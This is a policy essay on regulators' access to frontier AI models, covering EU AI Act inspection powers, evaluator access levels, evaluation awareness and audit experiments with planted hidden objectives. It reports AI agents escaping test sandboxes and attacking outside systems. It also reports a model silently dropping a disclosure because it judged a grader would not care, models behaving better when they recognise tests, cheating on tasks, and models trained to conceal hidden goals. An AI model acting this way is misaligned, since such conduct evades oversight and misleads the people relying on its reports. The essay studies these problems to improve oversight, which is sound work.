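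AISI's openness only partly supports the compromise. AISI has published success rates, costs and the weaknesses of its own setup, which gave British organisations usable advice. But its scores do not automatically restrict a model's release, so a developer has less reason to cheat on its tests than on the NSA's. Hatheway raises a different objection to the American arrangement, that intelligence agencies working closely with the industry are not independent reviewers. Publishing a threshold would not make them independent, but it would let outsiders notice if officials treated two similar models differently.

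De Mooy's other proposals would reveal almost nothing about the tests. She wants a time limit on reviews, with release as the default when it expires. Any developer the government restricts would get a written reason and a right to appeal. She also wants prompt public notice of restrictions and yearly figures on how many models the government has reviewed. If these rules had covered the export-control order in June, Anthropic would have had a stated reason to answer and a way to appeal, and its customers would have known why the model was no longer available.

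## The European Union's power to open a model

The European Commission can order a developer to give it access to a model, including the weights, whereas AISI and CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. The Commission's power comes from the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which it has been able to enforce through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. The Act also requires the Commission to give reasons when it demands access and to hear the developer before it imposes a fine, which is part of what De Mooy wanted from American officials.

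### From documents to fines

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's powers as an escalating sequence.

First, Article 53 requires providers, the companies that put models on the market, to document them. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", such as assessing that risk and reporting serious incidents. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to affect the EU market, public health, security or fundamental rights.

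Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for these documents and anything else it needs to assess compliance. A request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so when the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider has complied, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. For a risk investigation, the Office does not have to show that the documents were inadequate, so it can look for a danger that nobody at the company has written down.

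If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, a request to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". Evidence from inside a model could therefore have direct legal consequences.

Article 101 sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access.

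### What Article 2 allows

The AI Act mentions access through APIs (interfaces that let other software use a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It leaves the details to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 2 of the regulation lists the kinds of access that the Commission may demand:

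- access through an API
- internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- access to inspect and modify the system's state while someone interacts with the model.

The last item could describe an experiment like Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant". The regulation never uses the words "activations" or "interpretability", and "system state" could also cover things like an agent's files and memory. But an evaluator with the right equipment and access to the weights could compute the activations.

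The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, which helps when it doesn't know which internal tools exist. The provider must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed. Otherwise the provider could comply by offering an interface too slow for thousands of test prompts.

The Commission can even require the provider to turn off logging of what the evaluators do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This keeps the test questions secret from the provider, but it also removes a record that could show the provider whether an evaluator had misused the model. The Commission could reduce this problem by keeping its own log.

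To use these powers, the Commission must specify the components, conditions and deadline in a formal decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. An official checking only whether a provider filed its documents would have trouble justifying a demand for weights. A provider could also argue in court that the AI Act mentions source code but not weights, although the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover weights too.

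### Experts, hearings and urgent orders

The Commission can appoint outside experts to conduct evaluations. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such links do not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban on them would be hard to apply to work on model internals, because few people outside the developers have examined a frontier model's activations. Providers can object to an expert in writing, and experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols.

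Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The provider receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers, but may not share the contents with the provider's staff. So in a dispute about what a pattern of activations means, these experts might be unable to discuss a crucial document with the engineers who built the model.

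The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, normally up to a total of ten years. A provider might have deleted the model by then.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. This requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. The effect could be much like the American shutdown of Claude Fable 5, but the Commission would have to identify a rule the provider appeared to have broken. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* quotes a recital that gives providers further procedural rights under the EU's rules on product surveillance.

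### What signatories promise

Providers can follow a voluntary code to show that they meet their duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the code's safety and security commitments, which apply to models with systemic risk. Following these commitments is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

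A signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report describes the model's architecture, training and intended behaviour, and includes its system prompt. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It gives all the test results that matter for systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. Officials can ask for more examples, which makes it harder for a company to send only favourable ones.

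The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, so it sees more than officials in California normally do. But signatories set their own risk thresholds, as developers do under the American state laws. The Code adds the requirements that the thresholds be measurable and that at least one lie beyond what the model can already do.

Signatories also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test the model. There are exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed and for a company that searched early but found nobody suitable. Evaluators should have enough staff and computing power, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. "As appropriate", they also get access to the following:

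- the model's activations
- its logits, which are the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens
- its gradients, which show how small changes to its internal numbers would affect a chosen result
- the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

They may also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The Code treats it as useful but imperfect evidence, and suggests removing training data that could teach a model to write unfaithful reasoning, which does not match how the model reached its answer. After release, signatories give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the chains of thought, including those hidden from ordinary users. If a model's reasoning becomes harder for people to read, the company may need to tell the AI Office, because the change could weaken its safeguards.

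The Code does not require a company to explain how its model works. It lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk, and it allows but does not require evaluators to use the model's activations.

### Incident reports

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

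| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights by a person or by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report analyses the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs and any failure of the safeguards. A company could describe both of these factors without examining the model's activations, but it might then be unable to explain why the same inputs usually cause no harm.

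A $5 million break-in like the one imagined for California would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if the model had not deceived anyone. It is less clear whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models.

### What each level of access permits

The word "appropriate" leaves open to argument what access evaluators should get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make it more precise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They place grey-box access, which opens some of the internals, between black-box and white-box access.

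| Access | What evaluators can do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product | Only what filters and usage limits leave visible, once the public already has the model |
| Black-box | Send prompts, turn off filters, use a version without safety training, and sometimes read the chain of thought | Which dangerous skills and weaknesses appear in a sample of answers |
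| Grey-box | Also see token probabilities and some activations, and train the model further on their own data | How likely particular answers are, and whether a little training brings out hidden abilities |
| White-box | Also read and change all activations, use gradients, and test the safety filters separately | Which behaviours ordinary prompts fail to trigger, and which internal patterns accompany them |

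Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers will probably never see it:

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

With token probabilities, she can calculate that answer's probability without waiting for the model to produce it. She multiplies the probability of its first token by the probability of each later token, given those before it. But she has to know which answer to check, and the same instructions worded differently have a different probability. White-box methods can search more widely, using gradients to find changes that make a dangerous answer more likely. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods exposed harmful abilities that prompts alone had missed.

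Charnock and colleagues match each level of access to a standard in the Code. Black-box access is "best practice", grey-box is "the state of the art", and white-box is "more innovative". Any of these may be appropriate under the Code, so a company could argue that black-box access is enough. That would be hard to defend for a major new model, because the Code also requires signatories to conduct evaluations that are at least state of the art, which in Charnock and colleagues' scheme points to grey-box access.

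The length of access also matters. Twenty business days is four weeks, whereas outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that failed. An interpretability team would probably need even longer if it first had to learn how the model represents concepts.

### Security and cost

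Developers have good reason to worry about deeper access. Charnock and colleagues write that an evaluator could use token probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture, and that white-box access might reveal parts of the weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies might carry one developer's methods to another. Developers also need staff to supervise evaluators, and a four-week evaluation may delay a release.

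Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work without taking a copy of the model. They can get activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work in a secure room at the company. Temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of every action would discourage misuse, and a single contact at the company would save staff time. Other industries already use many of these safeguards.

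The reply is convincing for a short visit by a few people, but Charnock and colleagues concede that some of the privacy-protecting tools it relies on are still too slow or cumbersome for large models. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks because companies already volunteer for outside evaluations, but this evidence is weaker because companies have mostly volunteered for limited access over short periods. The Commission's power to switch off logs also conflicts with the advice to record every action, unless someone other than the developer keeps the record.

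### From the talks in May to December

In May 2026, the Commission had to rely on AI companies to grant it access voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, which AISI had already tested, the two sides had not yet discussed access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had not decided which of its departments or agencies would use OpenAI's model. Its spokesperson promised the necessary security precautions but did not describe them.

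The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

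In October, it questioned OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests and attacked three organisations' systems. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who accepts the exemption for the test itself but says the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Courts may have to settle the question. If they agree with the doubters, the Commission could lose its power over some of the models it most needs to examine, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

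In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not yet used its power to demand access to a model in either case.

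### Thirty-six people and a set of weights

Even with full access, the Office might struggle to use it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. If they all worked in teams of six and each test took 20 business days, they could complete about 66 tests in a working year of 220 days. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The unit could therefore test about 16 models a year for all four, if its staff did nothing else. That is probably enough for selected investigations but not for routine inspection of every new version.

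The unit would need cybersecurity specialists to judge whether a model's attack works, but tracing the mechanism inside the model that produced the attack would take researchers who have trained sparse autoencoders or run similar experiments. The unit would also need engineers to run the model at scale without leaking it, and lawyers to turn the results into findings that a provider could contest.

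Interpretability tools are a harder problem because researchers fit each sparse autoencoder or Jacobian lens to a particular model. The Office would have to build new tools for each provider's models or borrow the provider's. Borrowing would be less work, and the right to employee-level access should allow it, but officials would then be checking a company with its own tools. They could test those tools on cases with known answers, for example by training a copy of the model to hide a fact and seeing whether the tool finds it.

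There is also no agreed standard for what counts as a worrying result. A detector might catch nine out of ten deceptive answers and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. If 10 answers in 10,000 are deceptive, it will flag 9 of them and about 100 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. A provider could reasonably deny that a flag amounts to "serious and substantiated concern". A useful standard would require evaluators to publish a tool's error rates and show that changing the suspicious pattern changes the model's behaviour. It should also require a second team to repeat the work, because earlier studies of one mechanism reached contradictory conclusions.

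Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Such teams could learn a company's tools from the people who built them, although daily contact might make the teams less independent. The Commission can already demand internal access for a particular evaluation, but a permanent team would probably need a new law or the company's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, a few days after it declined to give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1.

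Martino Lena supports access but argues that it is not enough, because providers still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. When GPT-6 Astra refused a request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena considers this defensible but wants the AI Office to publish a list of such choices and require every provider to explain the ones it makes. Better access would remove some of the uncertainty here, since evaluators could give the same task to a version of Astra without safety training. If that version also refused, someone would still have to decide how to score the refusal.

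## Models that recognise a test, and what their internals show

Officials usually test a model to learn how it will behave with real users. A test shows this only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, and a model that recognises the test may not. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Because of it, a model's legibility to institutions depends partly on the legibility of its internals. An official cannot tell from good answers alone whether an ordinary user would have received them too, but the model's activations might show whether it took the situation for a test.

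### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose an agency runs 3,000 independent tests and the model passes them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

Now suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and may behave differently when it does. Only the other 300 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the bound rises to 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. For a model that handles a million conversations a day, this raises the upper bound from 1,000 failures a day to 10,000.

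Even 1% is too optimistic if the 300 unrecognised tests differ from the others. A model probably recognises a mild test less often than one that offers it a chance to steal its own weights. The agency could then have decent evidence about how the model handles mild requests and almost none about how it handles dangerous ones.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5 reports about 3,200 investigations of the model by an automated auditor, which used each of about 1,600 starting instructions twice. If both runs always gave the same result, a clean record would count as only 1,600 tests, and the bound would be about 0.19% instead of 0.09%.

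Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. An official therefore needs to know how often a model recognises a test and how much this changes its behaviour. Researchers have published many figures on how often models recognise tests, but few on how much their behaviour changes as a result.

### How often models notice

Some tests are easy to spot. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists clues that earlier researchers had identified, such as testing vocabulary, a tool for submitting answers, and an unusually formal exchange. A model can also recognise a particular test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers.

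In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that during an experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker who worked on the study said the rise looked like a result of training for capability. If so, developers may unintentionally increase evaluation awareness by making models more capable.

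A model can notice a test without mentioning it. AISI, the British institute, gave Opus 5 work as an AI research agent to see whether it would sabotage safety research. AISI used new methods to make the tasks realistic, and Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of them. But when AISI showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was real use and which was a synthetic copy, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, Mythos 5 88%, and the older Opus 4.7 72%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In Anthropic's own audit, Opus 5 mentioned tests less often than all three earlier models in the comparison, and Anthropic does not know why.

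So an official who counted mentions could conclude that Opus 5 was the least aware of these models, even though it was the best at telling a test from real use. The 95% measures what the model can do when someone asks it to look for differences, which may be more than it does during ordinary work, so it is not a recognition rate either.

Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point. Anthropic uses a classifier to catch implausible details in an auditor's messages before they reach the model. It distinguishes clues in the environment from clues in the task itself, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information. Removing the task clues would often remove the temptation being tested.

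### A direction for test awareness

Developers have therefore looked for evaluation awareness in the model's activations. Researchers collect prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use, run the model on both, and record its activations at some layer. The usual formula for the direction that separates them is a difference of averages:

v = (average activation on test-like prompts) − (average activation on ordinary prompts)

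They then steer the model away from this direction, subtracting it from each activation *h* with strength α, and rerun the tests:

h′ = h − αv

If *v* captures awareness of tests and little else, the model should now process a test much as it would an ordinary request. If misbehaviour was rare before the change and is common after it, this suggests that awareness of the test had been suppressing the misbehaviour.

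Any large change to a model's activations can make it behave oddly, so researchers also repeat the tests with changes of the same size in random directions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 tests with its activations unchanged, in 50 when researchers suppress the awareness direction, and in 25 on average with random directions. Disruption alone would account for about 5 of the 30 extra cases, and the other 25 or so would depend on the awareness direction.

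In 2025, Hua and colleagues tried the method on a model they had trained to add type hints, a harmless kind of label in computer code, only when it recognised a test. Suppressing the awareness direction made the model write code during a test as it did for users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites this as evidence that adjusting activations can undo the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. The method can work, at least when training has tied one simple habit to the recognition of a test.

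### From Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, gave Anthropic a pressing reason to use the method. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic, AISI and Apollo all found the model much better than its predecessors at recognising tests. Anthropic wrote that the model would "generally behave unusually well after making this observation". Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on some prompts that resembled its own tests, and it left those prompts out of Opus 4.5's training. It also began steering against evaluation awareness as a check, and did so for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

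Anthropic reported that suppressing these representations in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the business deploying it, while other test results changed little. Anthropic inferred that the model might be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than its tests suggested. It suggested as an alternative that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises an attempt at misuse, in which case the model would also consider this when dealing with a real criminal.

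For a regulator, the first explanation means that the published scores are too good, while the second means that they are accurate and the steering broke a safeguard that would have worked in use. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the system card, that the second explanation should not be very hard to test. Anthropic could, for instance, check whether the same steering makes the model more cooperative with misuse attempts from real traffic, where there is no test to recognise.

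Some months later, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". OpenAI, however, writes that awareness of a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and gives Sonnet 4.5 and its own model o3 as examples.

In July 2026, Anthropic's white-box checks of Opus 5 relied on reading the model's activations, and its account of them includes no steering experiment. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activations at each token into a short English description. A Claude-based investigator applied it to transcripts that other monitors had flagged, looking for places where the descriptions did not match the model's visible reasoning.

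One of these transcripts came from an expense audit whose instructions mentioned no test or grader. Opus 5 noticed that a single receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions at those tokens read "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the doubled total without the note.

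This is an alarming thing to find in an expense report, and nobody could have found it by reading the model's text. But the descriptions themselves come from a trained model, which might produce a plausible phrase that the activations don't justify. The evidence is also weaker than the evidence for the step from Dallas to Texas, because nobody suppressed the supposed representation of a grader to see whether the missing note came back.

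The newest figures come from Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026 together with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) describes Anthropic's method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, and Opus 5 in 32%.

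If an agency counted only the remaining 57% of 3,000 clean tests, the bound on the failure rate would be 3 ÷ 1,710, or about 0.18%, much lower than in the example with 90% recognition. But a transcript with a score of 5 can still contain weak signs of awareness, or awareness with no visible link to a choice, so 1,710 is probably too many.

### Better conduct or better recognition

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports what looks like a clear improvement. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, and Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

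| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice | Scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 recognised more tests, but that can't be the whole explanation for why it escaped less, because Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 and escaped about a sixth as often. The awareness scores and escape rates come from different tests, though, and a model might be unusually alert to sandboxes in particular. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

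cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a judge can find that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts without establishing whether the choice became safer. A model that thinks it is in a test may refuse a harmful request to look good, or it may carry one out because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. An official can't use a figure that combines both cases to correct a failure rate.

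A small outside experiment, which needed no access to internals, found that telling a model it is being tested can change how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to take a dishonest shortcut, and added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. It made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it.

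If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the attempts without the line, it cheats more than 34% of the time when it suspects nothing. For example, if it was suspicious in half of those attempts and cheated in 7% of that half, it must have cheated in 61% of the others to average 34%. The share in which it was actually suspicious is unknown. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, chosen because an earlier experiment had found this line the most telling, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The model cheated anyway on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws.

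The experiment by Apollo and OpenAI supports the same conclusion. The model acted covertly more often when researchers removed remarks about a test from its written reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. These findings are compatible if the effect varies between models, as it did between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. In that case, an official would need to measure the effect again for every version.

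### What else the direction might carry

The result of a steering experiment depends on what the suppressed direction represents. Test-like prompts differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides being tests. AISI notes that its own scenarios have higher stakes than the real traffic it compares them with, so a model could tell them apart by the stakes alone. A direction built from such prompts would represent some mixture of "this is a test" and "this is serious". Suppressing it might make the model careless, and the resulting misbehaviour would look like proof that the model had behaved well only because it recognised a test. Comparing the result with the effect of suppressing random directions doesn't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to represent any concept strongly. A better comparison would be a direction for high stakes, taken from real requests.

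The opposite error can occur when a direction misses part of the model's awareness, so the model keeps behaving well during the supposedly unaware rerun. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's steering of Opus 4.6 made the model mention tests less often but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. If behaviour changes little in such an experiment, awareness might matter little, or the researchers might not have removed enough of it. A developer could help tell these explanations apart by checking, during the rerun, whether the model can still pick out the test from a pair of transcripts.

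Redwood Research, an organisation that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, makes a broader objection in its review of the assessment of Mythos Preview. It argues that success at aligning a model and success at assessing it are not independent. If training had gone wrong, the model might also be better at hiding the problem, so the assessment would be least reliable when it mattered most.

Some invented figures make the point clearer. Before testing, an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model passes 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the official's estimate to about 0.5%:

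(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.005

If a misaligned model recognises the tests and passes 90% of the time, the estimate falls only to 4.6%, so the official learns almost nothing. White-box checks are valuable if they lower that 90%, but nobody has measured how much they lower it. Redwood does not consider this critical for models at the level of Mythos Preview, which it thinks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It expects such assessments to matter more in decisions about later models.

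Anthropic is also using its own product to help judge that product. In the Opus 5 review, a Claude-based investigator examined the transcripts and Claude sorted the findings into themes, then people reviewed the output. The activations came largely from an early snapshot of the model rather than the released version. To its credit, Anthropic discloses all this, and few people could read thousands of transcripts by hand. But a blind spot shared by the investigator and the model would not appear in the results.

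### What outsiders have repeated, and what a regulator could check

Outside researchers have reproduced parts of the method on models with public weights. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) rebuilds Hua and colleagues' probe for six such models, from Qwen3-8B to a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama, and steers the models towards and away from awareness of being tested. Its test-like prompts come from collections such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Like the outside trial of the Jacobian lens, this work supports the technique but cannot confirm Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 or Mythos 5.2.

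AISI has come closest to an independent check of a leading Claude model. It ran its own tests on Opus 5 before release, without external safety filters and with full access to the model's written reasoning. Anthropic printed AISI's findings word for word, including the statement that AISI could not be confident that good performance represented behaviour in deployment. AISI could not rule out that Opus 5 had silently recognised the tests and acted accordingly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that another outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

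A regulator who has only the system cards can still check that Anthropic discusses evaluation awareness, read how it defines its scores, follow the trend from 32% to 43%, and notice when a steering experiment in one card has no counterpart in the next. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, is a review of this kind. Without testing the models, Simula compared Anthropic's card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and judged how transparent and verifiable the cards were.

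She cannot check whether the 43% is right. Its meaning is also uncertain, since cheema complains of confusing wording and incomplete results. To turn "modest increases" in misuse into a corrected failure rate, she would need the number of failures with and without steering, the results for each random direction, the strength α, and the prompts that defined the direction. Anthropic could publish the counts without revealing anything about its weights, and it could give the prompts to AISI or the AI Office in confidence to keep them out of later models' training data.

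With those details, the European Commission could repeat the experiment itself, using its power to inspect and modify a running model. It could also choose its own prompts, including misuse attempts from real traffic, and check whether suppressing test awareness still makes the model more cooperative. A government without such access could at least copy peralice's experiment through an ordinary interface. It could run every test with and without a line announcing the test, and publish both failure rates.

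## Audit experiments with and without access to internals

A government that can only use a model's ordinary interface needs to know how much it is missing. Researchers have tried to measure this by planting a fault in a model, giving auditors different tools, and counting how often the auditors find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check the auditors' findings, which nobody can do with a commercial model whose faults are unknown.

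### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known early exercise of this kind is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in March 2025. They trained a model to be a reward hacker, which pursues high scores in training even when the scores reward the wrong thing. Part of this training used documents instead of example conversations. They also trained the model to conceal its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a much larger later study.

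In one technique from the 2025 study, the auditor makes a chat model write the user's next message. The model normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation and learns to keep its secret in that role, so it may reveal the secret when it writes as the user. The auditor doesn't need to see any activations, but does need more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window allows.

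Four attempts are too few to show how much any tool contributed. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, and the teams may have differed in skill as well as method. A team also can't repeat the game once it has learned the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough for auditors to find the models that were sandbagging.

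### AuditBench's 56 models

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They took Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with public weights, and trained copies of it to each play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

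Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had shown it. Many of the models then readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version used examples of successful concealment, and the stricter version also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

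The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI system counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Each of the 13 set-ups got 896 runs, 16 on every model.

With three of the black-box tools, the investigator can make the target write the user's messages, give it plain text to continue without any chat format, or write the first words of the target's answer (prefilling). In the assisted versions of these tools, a helper model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results. The white-box tools include sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models that describe activations in words.

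| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Assisted text continuation | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Assisted writing of user messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
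| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

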